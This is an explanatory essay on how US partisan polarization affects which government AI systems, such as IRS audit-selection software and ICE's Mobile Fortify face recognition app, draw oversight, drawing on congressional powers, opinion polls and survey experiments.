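# How political polarization shapes which government AI systems face scrutiny

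## Government AI, the bodies that scrutinize it, and party polarization

Governments use AI to choose tax returns for audit, identify people in the street, check claims for benefits and sort job applications. A government AI system is any AI tool that a public body uses to make, support or carry out its decisions. Those decisions can take away a person's money, benefits or liberty, so people outside the agency sometimes examine the system. Legislators write letters and hold hearings, auditors inspect the system, citizens sue and journalists investigate. This outside examination is called scrutiny. Two American inquiries suggest that party has something to do with which systems are scrutinized.

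In March 2024, when Joe Biden was president, House Republicans Jim Jordan and Harriet Hageman opened an inquiry into the use of AI at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). They alleged that the government was monitoring millions of Americans' bank accounts without legal process (House Judiciary Committee, *Chairman Jordan and Rep. Hageman Open Inquiry into IRS's Use of AI*, 2024). In September 2025, when Donald Trump was president, eight Democratic senators and Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with them, wrote to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) telling it to stop using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that lets officers scan a stranger's face and look the person up in federal databases (Office of Sen. Edward Markey, 2025).

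No Democrat signed the first letter and no Republican signed the second, though both groups complained of much the same threat to privacy and civil liberties. Perhaps each party worries about surveillance only when the other party runs the government. Or perhaps Republicans distrust tax collectors and Democrats distrust immigration officers, whoever is president. Both systems may also have been risky enough that somebody would have objected anyway. The letters alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

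### What the systems do, and which ones count as high-impact

Government AI does four main kinds of work. Some systems select cases for staff to examine. The IRS announced in 2023 that AI would help it detect tax cheating and choose cases, so the software produces a shortlist and staff do the audits. Other systems identify people, as Mobile Fortify does when it matches a face to a name. Some decide, meaning that their output takes effect without anyone stepping in, as when an identity check on a benefits website compares a claimant's face with a stored photograph and refuses the login. Others advise and leave the choice to a person, as when software scores job applicants and a manager picks one. Advising can be close to deciding, because an official with many files to review may simply follow the score.

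The federal government has a label for the uses with the most at stake. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for agencies, defines high-impact AI in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the memorandum numbered M-25-21. AI is high-impact when its output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on at least one of these:

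- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including classified information

A system can count as high-impact even when a human is in charge. OMB also presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including face recognition in law enforcement, fraud detection in government services, decisions on whether someone stays eligible for a benefit, and pre-employment screening for federal jobs. An agency can rebut the presumption in writing, but must then publish a summary of its reasons. The list doesn't name the selection of tax returns for audit, though the general definition may well cover it.

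Before deploying a system with this label, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. Someone who had no part in developing the system must review the assessment. After deployment, the agency must monitor performance, train the operators and, where appropriate, give the people affected a human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or switch the system off, and FedScoop (2026) reported that the deadline prompted some of them to alter their disclosures. However, an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements, small pilots are exempt, and the memorandum does not cover AI inside national security systems.

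Whether a system gets the label can depend on the words "principal basis", which agencies interpret for themselves. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, took the view that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the label, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Pre-employment screening is on OMB's presumed list, but only where the output is a principal basis for the decision, so software that officially only advises can avoid the label.

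The AI use case inventory is the public list of AI uses that each agency must report at least once a year. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* traces the practice to a 2020 executive order under the first Trump administration. The Biden administration continued it, and it has now lasted through two changes of party. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies may certify common commercial products on a form instead of describing each use, but must report every high-impact use individually. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reported that the 2025 edition listed 3,611 uses at 56 agencies. The inventory is the closest thing to a full list of what outsiders could examine, but it is incomplete because agencies write their own entries and the Defense Department and intelligence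 agencies do not have to contribute.

### Who can examine these systems, and what they can compel

Congress has the widest powers, and its majority party holds nearly all of them. Both chambers work through committees, which are chaired by members of the majority and can issue subpoenas, legally binding demands for records or testimony. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024) reports that almost all House committees let the chair issue subpoenas alone, while most Senate committees require the consent of the ranking member, who leads the minority on the committee. Rapallo (2026), in *Mapping Minority Investigative Powers in Congress*, dates the House practice to the Republican takeover of 1995. Dan Burton, the oversight chairman who became notorious for using this power, issued more than 1,000 subpoenas, overwhelmingly about Democratic party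 and government officials.

A congressional subpoena is slow to enforce. If an official refuses to comply, the chamber can vote for a contempt charge, but the federal prosecutor who would bring it belongs to the executive branch, which claims the right to decline. Congress can sue instead, but the president can claim executive privilege, a qualified right to keep presidential deliberations confidential. Most of the information Congress receives is provided voluntarily. The majority can also try to ban spending on an AI system, though the president can veto the bill.

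The minority party cannot compel testimony, a hearing or an official investigation. Its members can write letters, but agencies need not reply. The senators who wrote about Mobile Fortify asked for answers by October 2, 2025, and on November 3 four of them wrote again because ICE had sent none. Minority members can also question witnesses at hearings and invite a few of their own. They can move for a subpoena, but the motion passes only if some of the majority vote with them. They can introduce bills, but they can't make the majority bring one to a vote. *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (2026), from Rep. Pramila Jayapal's office, announced a bill that four Democrats introduced in February 2026 to stop immigration and border officers from using face recognition.

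One statute does give the minority party a right to documents. Since 1928 federal agencies have had to provide information requested by any seven members of the House oversight committee or any five members of its Senate counterpart. Rapallo's history of this right shows how hard it can be to enforce. Democrats invoked it in 2017 to get records about a government lease held by Trump's company, and the Trump administration refused. They sued and dropped the case only after the Biden administration had handed over most of the records. The dispute lasted seven years. In 2023 the House's Republican majority adopted a rule that the committee chair must be one of the seven. If courts accept the rule, the House minority will be unable to use the statute without the chair's agreement. The Senate has no such rule. When Democrats ran the House under Biden, they limited a different information-gathering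 right of the Republican minority.

A minority party has a better route through the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body that works for Congress. GAO gives requests from ranking members the same priority as requests from committee chairs, and agencies must by law open their records to it. If an agency refuses, GAO can send a written demand, wait twenty days, report the refusal and then sue. GAO has sued only once, against Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, and a court dismissed the case in 2002. Congress responded in 2017 with a law confirming GAO's right to sue, which the Senate passed 99 to 0. GAO can recommend changes but cannot order them. Pascrell (2024), a House Democrat then in the minority, asked GAO to review the IRS's AI about three weeks before the Republican inquiry began. He wanted to know what the agency used AI for, whether its policies followed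 accepted practice and what difficulties it faced. He was seeking scrutiny of an agency run by his own party's president, though in milder terms than the Republicans used.

Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, have a legal right to their agency's records and can subpoena documents from contractors. Like GAO, they can recommend changes but cannot order them. They are more vulnerable than GAO because a president can remove them. Trump fired a group of them in January 2025, which Rapallo says broke the law.

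Courts have the most power to compel agencies. A judge can order an agency to hand over documents or stop using a system, but only if someone with a concrete injury sues and has a law to rely on. People cannot sue under M-25-21, because OMB wrote into it that it creates no rights for the public. Someone harmed by a badly tested system must instead rely on the Constitution, privacy or administrative law, or another statute. States can also sue the federal government, and states and cities can restrict what their own police and welfare offices use, but they cannot regulate a federal agency. The Democratic bill on face recognition would widen the courts' role by letting individuals and state attorneys general seek civil penalties.

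Journalists have almost no power to compel disclosure. Like anyone, they can request records under the Freedom of Information Act and sue if an agency withholds them. Yet both opening examples began with the press. Jordan and Hageman cited hidden-camera footage of an IRS employee that a media outlet had obtained, and the senators relied on reports by the news site 404 Media, some of which drew on leaked ICE emails. Leaks and secret recordings are more likely to expose systems that many people can see at work or that an insider dislikes. They may miss a scoring program in a benefits office if few people see it at work and no insider dislikes it.

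### Polarization, cues and motivated reasoning

Polarization is the growing distance between parties, and it comes in two forms. Issue polarization is a widening gap in policy views, as when Republican and Democratic voters move further apart on how many immigrants to deport. Affective polarization is growing dislike between the parties' supporters, as when a parent would be unhappy to see a child marry a supporter of the other party. The two forms lead to different predictions about opposition to Mobile Fortify. A Democrat who objects to the app because it is used for deportations should still object if a Democratic president keeps it, whereas an objection based on dislike of the current administration should fade once that administration leaves office.

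A partisan cue is information about which party runs, backs or opposes something, and people use it as a shortcut for judging that thing. For example, a Republican voter who has never heard of audit-selection software might read that House Republicans are investigating it and conclude that it must be bad. This may be sensible, since nobody has time to study every program.

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence to fit what one already believes or wants. If a face recognition tool named the right person 95 times out of 100 in a test, someone who favors deportations might focus on the high score, and an opponent on the one person in twenty it misidentified. The two might swap readings if the same tool caught tax cheats. Better information might help people who relied on a cue because they had nothing else to go on, but it will do less for people who interpret any information to suit their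 views.

### Telling partisan scrutiny from risk-based scrutiny

The most direct way to test whether partisanship, rather than risk, drives scrutiny is to follow one system through a change in the party that controls the executive branch. If Republicans who attacked the IRS's AI in 2024 lose interest once Trump's appointees run it, and the software has stayed the same, risk cannot explain the change. *How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight in the post-Trump era* (Reynolds and Maehr, 2023) makes this kind of comparison for oversight in general. Democrats controlled the House from 2019 through 2022, while the presidency passed from Trump to Biden. House committees held 405 hearings on the executive branch in the two years under Trump and 323 in the next two. They also sent roughly three times as many oversight letters under Trump.

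The pandemic also pushed committees from hearings to letters in 2020, which raised the count of letters under Trump. In 2021 the committee on the January 6 attack on the Capitol sent dozens of letters, many of them about the conduct of Trump and his former officials, which hides part of the decline in attention to the sitting government. Under Biden the Democrats also had laws to pass. The drop is real, but its size is uncertain, and a count of hearings can't show whether committees gave up serious matters or trivial ones. Scrutiny of a single AI system is also hard to compare across administrations because new officials may use it differently.

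Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will gain subpoena power while Trump still runs the agencies, as NPR's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list of Trump investigations* (2026) reported. This will end two years of unified Republican control. If hearings on ICE's face recognition multiply in 2027, the cause will probably be these new powers rather than greater concern, because Democrats were already objecting without them.

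Another method compares two systems of similar risk but different political associations at the same moment. A face recognition app for immigration officers and a face check that protects benefit accounts both use biometrics, and both can hurt people when they fail. If one draws letters, bills and lawsuits and the other draws nothing, risk alone doesn't explain the difference in attention. However, it is hard to establish that two systems carry similar risk. The high-impact label allows a rough comparison, but agencies apply it to their own systems, and a yes-or-no label leaves out how many people a system affects and how often it errs. The systems also differ in visibility, since bystanders can film an officer using the app. The comparison can show a mismatch between attention and risk, but not anyone's motive.

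The third method is an experiment that varies only the partisan label. Researchers describe the same AI system to everyone in a survey, but tell a random half that a Republican administration runs it and the other half that a Democratic one does. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference in support comes from the label. If, hypothetically, 60 percent of Republican respondents approved under the Republican label and 40 percent under the Democratic one, changing the label from Democratic to Republican would raise approval among Republicans by 20 points.

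This is the clearest evidence of cause, but it has two limits. First, committee chairs answer to donors, party leaders and voters, so they may not react as survey respondents do. Second, respondents can infer something about a system from the party's name. A Democrat who hears that the Trump administration runs a face recognition system may expect it to be used for deportations and rate it lower for that reason, not out of hostility to Republicans. Researchers can reduce the second problem by telling both groups exactly what the system does, whom it affects and how often it fails, so that respondents infer less from the party's name.

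## What polls show about party and trust in government AI

Polls show where Republicans and Democrats disagree about AI, though they can't isolate the effect of a party label as an experiment can. How much they disagree depends on the question. Someone can worry about AI, want the government to regulate it, and still doubt that the administration in office will regulate it well or use it fairly. Press accounts tend to treat these views as one. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*, for instance, reported that the party gap on AI regulation "shrinks to almost nothing", but in the poll it covered, 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

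Democrats and Republicans have similar levels of worry about AI, although a gap may now be opening. Most people in both parties want regulation, but support is moderately higher among Democrats. Party matters most for trust in the government to handle AI, because the more trusting party switches when the presidency changes parties.

### Worry about AI

In June 2025 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, asked 5,023 American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Fifty percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned, according to Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. (Pew counts independents who lean toward a party with that party.)

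The parties' equal level of concern about AI in 2025 was new. Republicans had been more worried since 2021, when only 31 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited. The Democratic figure rose to 46 percent in 2023 and 51 percent in 2025, while the Republican figure fell nine points between 2023 and 2025. The 2025 poll may have been taken just as the two trends crossed, so the parties may not stay equally worried.

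A newer poll does show a gap between the parties. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership of the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast in the United States. But the question partly measures views on policy. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) noted that Trump has resisted slowing AI down because he fears China would gain an advantage, so a Republican who worries about AI may still not want it to slow. The parties were close together on keeping AI under human control and protecting workers, which about eight in ten adults called extremely or very important.

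The party gap is also smaller on questions about harm than on the question about speed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,320 adults between June 16 and July 19, 2026. In its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 41 percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years. The margin of error was 3.5 points for the whole sample and larger for each party, so that difference could be chance. On personal privacy and data security, which Republicans raised as a concern about the IRS and Democrats about ICE, 74 percent of Democrats and 65 percent of Republicans expected AI to do harm.

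### Support for regulating AI

In the same survey, 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Fewer than one in ten in either party thought it had done too much. The parties disagreed mainly over whether current regulation was about right, as 31 percent of Republicans and 12 percent of Democrats thought.

That 22-point gap probably overstates the difference in what people want. Respondents were judging what "the government" has done, which in 2026 meant mainly Trump's government. A Republican who is content with the president might choose "about the right amount" for that reason alone.

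*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials from counties, cities and townships, both conducted under a Democratic president. The surveys asked 524 officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023 whether they agreed that the government should regulate AI. Agreement rose from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats, halving the gap from 32 points to 16. The release of ChatGPT between the two surveys is the most likely reason for the jump, though the researchers can't rule out other causes.

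The officials' expectations of AI differed much less by party than their policy preferences did. Most expected it to bring more surveillance (83 percent) and to threaten American democracy (53 percent), and Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers on most risks and benefits.

Loyalty to the president can't easily explain these results. Republican support for regulation grew under Joe Biden, whose administration would have done the regulating. Democrats supported regulation more than Republicans did both in this survey, taken under Biden, and in Annenberg's, taken under Trump, which suggests a lasting difference in how the parties see regulation. The comparison is loose because this survey covers officials and Annenberg's covers the public. The officials' survey also had only about 500 respondents in each round, so its party subgroups are small. And 52 percent of the officials felt too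 poorly informed to make decisions about AI, so their opinions may not have been firm.

### Trust in government, and how it changed sides

Pew has asked twice how much confidence people have in the U.S. government to regulate the use of AI effectively, first in August 2024, under Biden, and again on February 17–23, 2026, under Trump. Respondents could choose answers ranging from "a great deal" to "none", or "not sure". The second survey included 5,119 adults (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) breaks the answers down by party. The table gives the share with "not too much" confidence or none.

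| | Share of adults, 2026 | August 2024 | February 2026 | Change in points | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 45% | 70% | 61% | −9 | about −4 |
| Democrats | 49% | 54% | 74% | +20 | about +10 |
| All adults | 100% | 62% | 67% | +5 | |

In 2024 Republicans were 16 points more likely than Democrats to lack confidence, but in 2026 Democrats were 13 points more likely than Republicans to lack it, a swing of 29 points. The margin of error in 2026 was a little over two points for each party. If it was similar in 2024, the margin on the swing is about 4.5 points, so chance can't explain the swing.

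The national figure rose by only five points because it is a weighted average. The last column shows each party's change multiplied by its share of the population. The Democratic rise added about ten points and the Republican fall subtracted about four, for a net gain of about six. People who lean toward neither party, along with rounding, account for the one-point difference. If the Republican figure had fallen by 22 points instead of nine, the national figure would not have changed. Someone who saw only the national figure would conclude that Americans had become slightly more doubtful, when Democrats had become much more doubtful and Republicans less doubtful.

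The pattern is clearer in Pew's companion question about confidence in U.S. companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The overall share lacking confidence was 59 percent in both years, but it fell from 60 to 53 percent among Republicans and rose from 59 to 65 percent among Democrats, opening a 12-point party gap.

The party gap in trust isn't especially wide at any one time. At 13 points, it is smaller than the gap Annenberg found on whether the government has done too little. Trust stands out because its party gap reversed between the two presidents, while Democrats supported regulation more than Republicans did under both.

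The reason for the reversal is less clear. People may trust a government run by their own party, or they may have responded to what each government did. Biden issued an executive order in 2023 with new safety standards for AI, and Trump revoked it on returning to office. A Democrat who wants strict rules could lose confidence for that reason, without any hostility to Republicans. Anderson and Bishop's second survey gives the second explanation some support. Pew asked 3,605 adults on March 24–30, 2025, whether they trusted the United States, the European Union and China to regulate AI effectively. Among Democrats, 54 percent trusted the EU, which has a broad AI law, and 36 percent trusted the United States. Among Republicans, 33 percent trusted the EU and 54 percent trusted the United States.

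The timing suggests otherwise. Those interviews took place about two months into Trump's term, when Republicans were already the more trusting party even though the administration had done little on AI beyond undoing Biden's policies. Policy also doesn't explain the Republican shift well. Most Republicans think the government has done too little to regulate AI, yet Republicans became more confident that it would regulate effectively. Both mechanisms probably play a role, and polls alone can't separate them.

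Trust in information from federal agencies follows a similar pattern. AP-NORC (2026) and USAFacts, a nonprofit that publishes government data, polled 1,036 adults from July 29 to August 10, 2026, and compared the results with a 2024 survey. The share of Republicans with at least a moderate amount of trust in this information rose from 26 to 49 percent, while the share of Democrats fell from 72 to 41 percent. A 46-point Democratic lead became an 8-point Republican lead, a swing of 54 points. The margin of error was 4.1 points overall and larger for each party, which makes the current 8-point gap uncertain but not the swing.

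The swing in confidence on AI is about half that size, though the comparison is rough because the questions differ. One likely reason for the smaller swing is that many people doubt any government's ability to regulate AI. Even with their own party in the White House, 54 percent of Democrats in 2024 and 61 percent of Republicans in 2026 lacked confidence.

Party control also seems to matter more than it used to. Thomson-DeVeaux and Sanders (2026), in *Mistrust of US government information is rising across major issues*, reported that the gap between the parties' trust in government information is now much wider than in Trump's first term. Independents grew more mistrustful under Biden and have stayed that way under Trump. Only vaccination showed no substantial party divide, with about six in ten Democrats, Republicans and independents having little or no trust in federal information on it.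 Perhaps Democrats distrust the administration's new vaccine advice, while many Republicans already distrusted the earlier advice. Republicans' renewed trust therefore doesn't extend to everything the government publishes. This matters for government AI because the inventories and test results that agencies publish are also federal information.

### Polls on particular government uses

Nearly all the polling covers confidence in the government to regulate AI, which differs from confidence in the government to use it. An agency that runs an audit-selection program or a face recognition app is using AI itself, rather than writing rules for companies and other users.

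Annenberg came closest to asking about use in a survey of 1,330 adults between February 17 and March 20, 2026. Among Republicans, 31 percent expected AI to have a positive impact on the effectiveness of government services and 26 percent a negative one. Among Democrats, 18 percent expected a positive impact and 37 percent a negative one. Of the thirteen areas of life Annenberg asked about across its two surveys, government services was the only one where optimists outnumbered pessimists in one party and the reverse was true in the other. On medical research, 57 percent of each party expected good results. The five-point lead for optimism among Republicans is based on about 500 people, so it may be due to chance. The difference between the parties is more reliable, but it is about as wide on jobs and the economy, so people may be reacting to how they think the country is going rather than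 to government AI in particular.

Polls with party breakdowns are hard to find for the systems that have drawn the most political attention, such as Mobile Fortify, ICE's face recognition app. The nearest evidence is *Immigration Enforcement, ICE, and Civil Liberties in the Second Trump Administration* (2026), by PRRI, a polling organization that studies religion and politics. It found that 54 percent of Republicans and 5 percent of Democrats favored letting ICE officers regularly conduct surveillance and arrests at sensitive places such as schools, hospitals and churches. The question did not mention AI. A poll that named ICE and its app would probably find a similar split, but mostly because of views on immigration enforcement, so it would reveal little about opinions of face recognition. Earlier polls that Hatz and colleagues reviewed found Americans fairly optimistic about AI in criminal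 justice, which suggests that the technology is less divisive than the agency using it.

The survey of local officials has some of the best evidence on public-sector uses of AI, though it covers support for rules, not trust. Fifty-five percent of the officials supported stricter requirements for AI in judicial decisions, and Democrats were more supportive than Republicans. Democrats were also more in favor of federal legislation on how local governments use AI. A Democrat was president at the time, so their interest in controlling government AI can't simply be opposition to Trump.

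Polls have paid little attention to party and trust in military AI. An August 2025 questionnaire from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) asked about international proposals on military AI, but not whether Americans trust their own armed forces to use it. In the same questionnaire, 67 percent of Republicans and 68 percent of Democrats had read or heard "a lot" or "some" about concerns over AI, so a difference in exposure couldn't explain any party gap, at least in that survey.

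A useful poll would name both the tool and the body that runs it. YouGov's *How much, if at all, would you trust an AI chatbot* (2026), a daily question dated October 5, does both by asking about a federal government chatbot that answers questions about government services. But the answers are hard to interpret because the government had launched such a chatbot on America.gov six days earlier. It first contradicted Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election and then stopped answering some political questions, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). A Democrat might conclude that the administration had interfered, and a Republican that the chatbot was biased from the start. Neither judgment would concern whether it gives correct advice on services such as passport renewal. Repeating the question under a Democratic president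 would be more informative than any single poll.

The largest gap in the polling is on systems the public rarely sees. Few polls break down by party what people think of software that selects tax returns for audit, flags benefit claims as suspicious or helps decide whether a treatment is covered. People may have no settled opinion about such software. But without these polls, nobody can compare public support for a low-profile benefits system with support for Mobile Fortify to see whether opinion depends on a system's risk or on politics.

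### Is AI becoming a party issue?

The evidence that opinion of AI itself is polarizing comes mostly from views of AI companies. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of prominent companies' reputations, 44 percent of Republicans and 35 percent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year (Washington Times, May 19, 2026). OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also grew in the same direction for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok. These results fit Pew's finding on confidence in companies, which came from a different question.

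Anthropic, another AI company, had a partisan gap of only one point. The chief executive of the Harris Poll called it the exception to a general shift to the right, but Anthropic first appeared in the ranking in 2026, so it had no earlier score for comparison. Its small gap is consistent with the idea that people take cues from the administration. Earlier in the year, Trump and his defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after it refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. One company is weak evidence, though, and the newspaper gave no sample size for the poll. The poll also measured corporate reputation, not opinions about government AI.

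The Annenberg Public Policy Center reached a different conclusion in the spring. Its *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) described AI regulation as the least polarized of eight policy areas in which respondents judged whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost to Trump in 2024, would have done a better or worse job than him. Seventy-three percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans thought Harris would have done better on AI regulation, a gap of 65 points. The gap was 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. Twenty-two percent in each party thought she would have done about the same on AI regulation, compared with 6 or 7 percent on immigration.

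A 65-point gap is still very large, even if it makes AI less partisan than immigration, one of the most partisan subjects in American politics. Once a question names the two candidates, most people answer by party, even on an issue they haven't thought much about.

People show weaker party loyalty when polls ask which party they trust on AI. In the September 2026 AP-NORC poll, 23 percent of adults trusted the Democratic Party more on AI, 21 percent the Republican Party, and 39 percent neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better on the issue. The 67 percent disapproval of Trump's handling of AI was also too high to come from Democrats alone.

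The partisan gap in demand for regulation shows no sign of widening. Between Annenberg's spring and summer surveys, the share who thought the government had done too little rose from 77 to 80 percent among Democrats and from 53 to 58 percent among Republicans. Most people in the second survey had also been in the first, so a change in who answered can't have hidden much widening. But four months is a short time to judge a trend, and neither party's change is large enough to rule out chance.

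Polarization is growing on questions that bring to mind who is in charge, whether the president or companies that people may associate with him. It hasn't yet spread to whether AI needs rules. A legislator of either party could defend an inquiry into a risky government system to most voters, but their own supporters would probably be more receptive when the other party runs the system. The agreement on rules may be fragile. Hatz and colleagues point to research suggesting that on polarized issues people tend to adopt the positions of their own party's politicians and rely less on arguments. If leading Republicans began to treat AI regulation as a Democratic cause, the Republican majority for it could shrink quickly.

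## Experiments that change only the political setting

Polls can show that Democrats and Republicans swapped opinions when the presidency changed parties, but they can't show that the new president caused the swap. Research on privacy has the same problem. In the summer of 2020, with Trump in office, Republicans were 9 percentage points more likely than Democrats to accept the government collecting data on them to prevent terrorism. A year later, with Biden in office, Democrats were 9 points more likely. *Political Affiliation Influences Our Fear of Data Collection*, a Scientific American article by the researchers who ran these surveys, concludes that Americans tolerate surveillance more when the president shares their politics.

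They may be right, and the swap persisted when they controlled for age, gender, race and education. But the attack on the Capitol in January 2021 came between the two surveys. A Democrat who pictured foreign plots in 2020 may have pictured far-right militias in 2021, and some Republicans may have begun to wonder whether "terrorism" now meant people like them. The reversal that Pew Research Center found in confidence about regulating AI has the same weakness, since policies and events changed along with the president.

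*Support for AI Development* (2024), which measures American opinion daily, found that average Republican support for developing AI rose above Democratic support in December 2024, a month after Republicans won the presidency and both chambers of Congress. It suggests, only as a hypothesis, that people back powerful technologies more when their party has more power. Biden was still president that December, so the first Republican lead can't be a reaction to how Trump's agencies used AI.

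An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning people to different political settings at the same time, but researchers can't assign people their party. If Republicans react to a change of setting and Democrats don't, the change caused the Republican reaction, but the difference between the parties could come from anything that distinguishes their supporters, such as age or where they live.

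### AI as a replacement for the other party's officials

Trump first appointed Jerome Powell as chair of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and Biden later reappointed him. In *Ad Machina*, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025) used this to vary Powell's apparent party without deceiving anyone. In the summer of 2024, they told about 2,500 Americans about either Trump's appointment of Powell or Biden's, then asked how much they would support letting AI set the Fed's base interest rate. Support for AI was higher among respondents told about the other party's president than among those told about their own party's.

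The researchers expected this because AI can look less partisan than a person. People who trust the official in charge have little reason to hand the decision to a machine, but people who see that official as an opponent may prefer one.

Their headline figure is that seeing Powell as belonging to the other party raised support for AI by over 45 percent. This is a complier average causal effect, which differs from a simple comparison of the two groups. Some respondents will have had a firm view of Powell already, and others will have ignored what they read. The message couldn't change how these people saw him, so including them dilutes the effect. The calculation corrects for the dilution by dividing one difference by another:

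complier effect = (difference in support for AI between the groups) ÷ (difference in the share who see Powell as belonging to the other party)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the message raised the share of people who saw Powell as an opponent by 40 percentage points and support for AI by 6 points. If the whole rise in support came from the 40 percent whose view of Powell changed, called the compliers, their support must have risen by 6 ÷ 0.4, or 15 points.

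The method assumes that the message affects support for AI only by changing how people see Powell, and that it doesn't push anyone's view of him in the opposite direction from the one intended. The first assumption is debatable, because reading Biden's name might annoy a Republican enough to favor any change at the Fed, whatever they think of Powell. The complier effect is also larger than the effect of the message on everyone. The effect on everyone is probably the better guide to politics, because many people also ignore partisan cues in the news. "Over 45 percent" may also mean a proportional rise rather than 45 percentage points. A proportional rise of that size would take support from, say, 20 percent to 29 percent.

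Americans don't face a real choice about AI setting interest rates, so respondents' answers have no consequences for them. The result is also only a comparison between two conditions, so support for an AI central banker can be higher under a political opponent and still be low.

Cornil, Claudy and Calderon Urbina (2025), in *Algorithm Aversion is Motivated*, found a similar pattern by looking at the existing policy instead of the official. Liberals were more willing to accept AI in policy-making when the existing policy leaned conservative, and conservatives were more willing when it leaned liberal. Neither side was consistently more favorable to AI, and each was more open to it when it might change a policy they disliked. This could explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether liberals or conservatives are more averse to algorithms, since the answer would depend on which policies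 the researchers asked about.

Each side also judged AI to be more impartial when the policy leaned the other way. That complicates the explanation in *Ad Machina*, because a sincere belief that AI is neutral should stay the same whatever the policy. Here the belief changed with what people stood to gain, as motivated reasoning predicts. According to a talk summary of *Algorithm Aversion is Motivated*, the pattern did not appear when the adviser was an academic or a consultant, so people weren't simply welcoming anyone who might upset a policy they disliked. Perhaps they already have fixed ideas about where academics and consultants stand, while AI is unfamiliar enough for them to see what they want in it. The published abstract gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it supports the direction of the finding but not its strength.

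Other experiments cast doubt on AI's reputation for neutrality. *Can AI enhance people's support for online moderation* describes six experiments in the United States, Spain and Poland, all preregistered, meaning that the hypotheses and methods were published in advance to prevent changes to fit the results. The team expected people to prefer AI to humans in online political settings because it would seem less biased, but participants consistently viewed the humans more favorably. The two sets of results are compatible if most people prefer a human by default and that preference weakens when the human is a political opponent.

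The reputation is also easy to damage. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short message that the chatbot was biased against the respondent's party cut its persuasive effect by 28 percent. An administration that replaced officials with AI could therefore lose the benefit quickly if its opponents convinced their supporters that the AI was biased.

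### Sheriffs, the FBI and two kinds of police software

The next experiment varied the agency that would use the AI. Schiff, Schiff and colleagues, in *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, surveyed 4,198 Americans between November 2021 and January 2022, weighting the sample to resemble likely voters. Each person read one short scenario. It had three parts, and each part came in two versions:

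- The user was either the local sheriff's office or the FBI.
- The software either predicted where crime was likely to occur, so that the agency could send officers there, or reviewed cases to detect misconduct by officers.
- The agency either admitted that it lacked the resources and expertise to use the software fully, or the scenario left the subject out.

This 2×2×2 design produced eight scenarios, which the researchers assigned at random. Every scenario also mentioned critics who thought such software might make errors and invade privacy. Respondents rated their support for the plan and their trust in the agency to use the software responsibly, both on five-point scales. They also rated their willingness to pay higher taxes for the software and to share personal data to improve it.

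People trusted the sheriff 0.27 points more than the FBI, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Support for the plan differed much less. It was 2.84 for the sheriff and 2.76 for the FBI, both slightly below the neutral midpoint of 3. About 42 percent of those who read about the FBI strongly opposed paying taxes or giving data for the software, compared with 35 percent of those who read about the sheriff.

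Republicans accounted for most of the gap in trust. They trusted the sheriff more than the FBI by 0.64 points, and strong Republicans did by 0.58, while strong Democrats trusted the sheriff slightly less, by 0.09. Biden was president at the time and most American sheriffs are Republicans, so the result is consistent with people distrusting AI in the hands of the other party. But it has other explanations. Sheriffs are local and usually elected, and the FBI is neither. The scenarios did not mention a party, and the FBI's director at the time was a Trump appointee. The researchers expected people to have more trust in agencies closer to the community.

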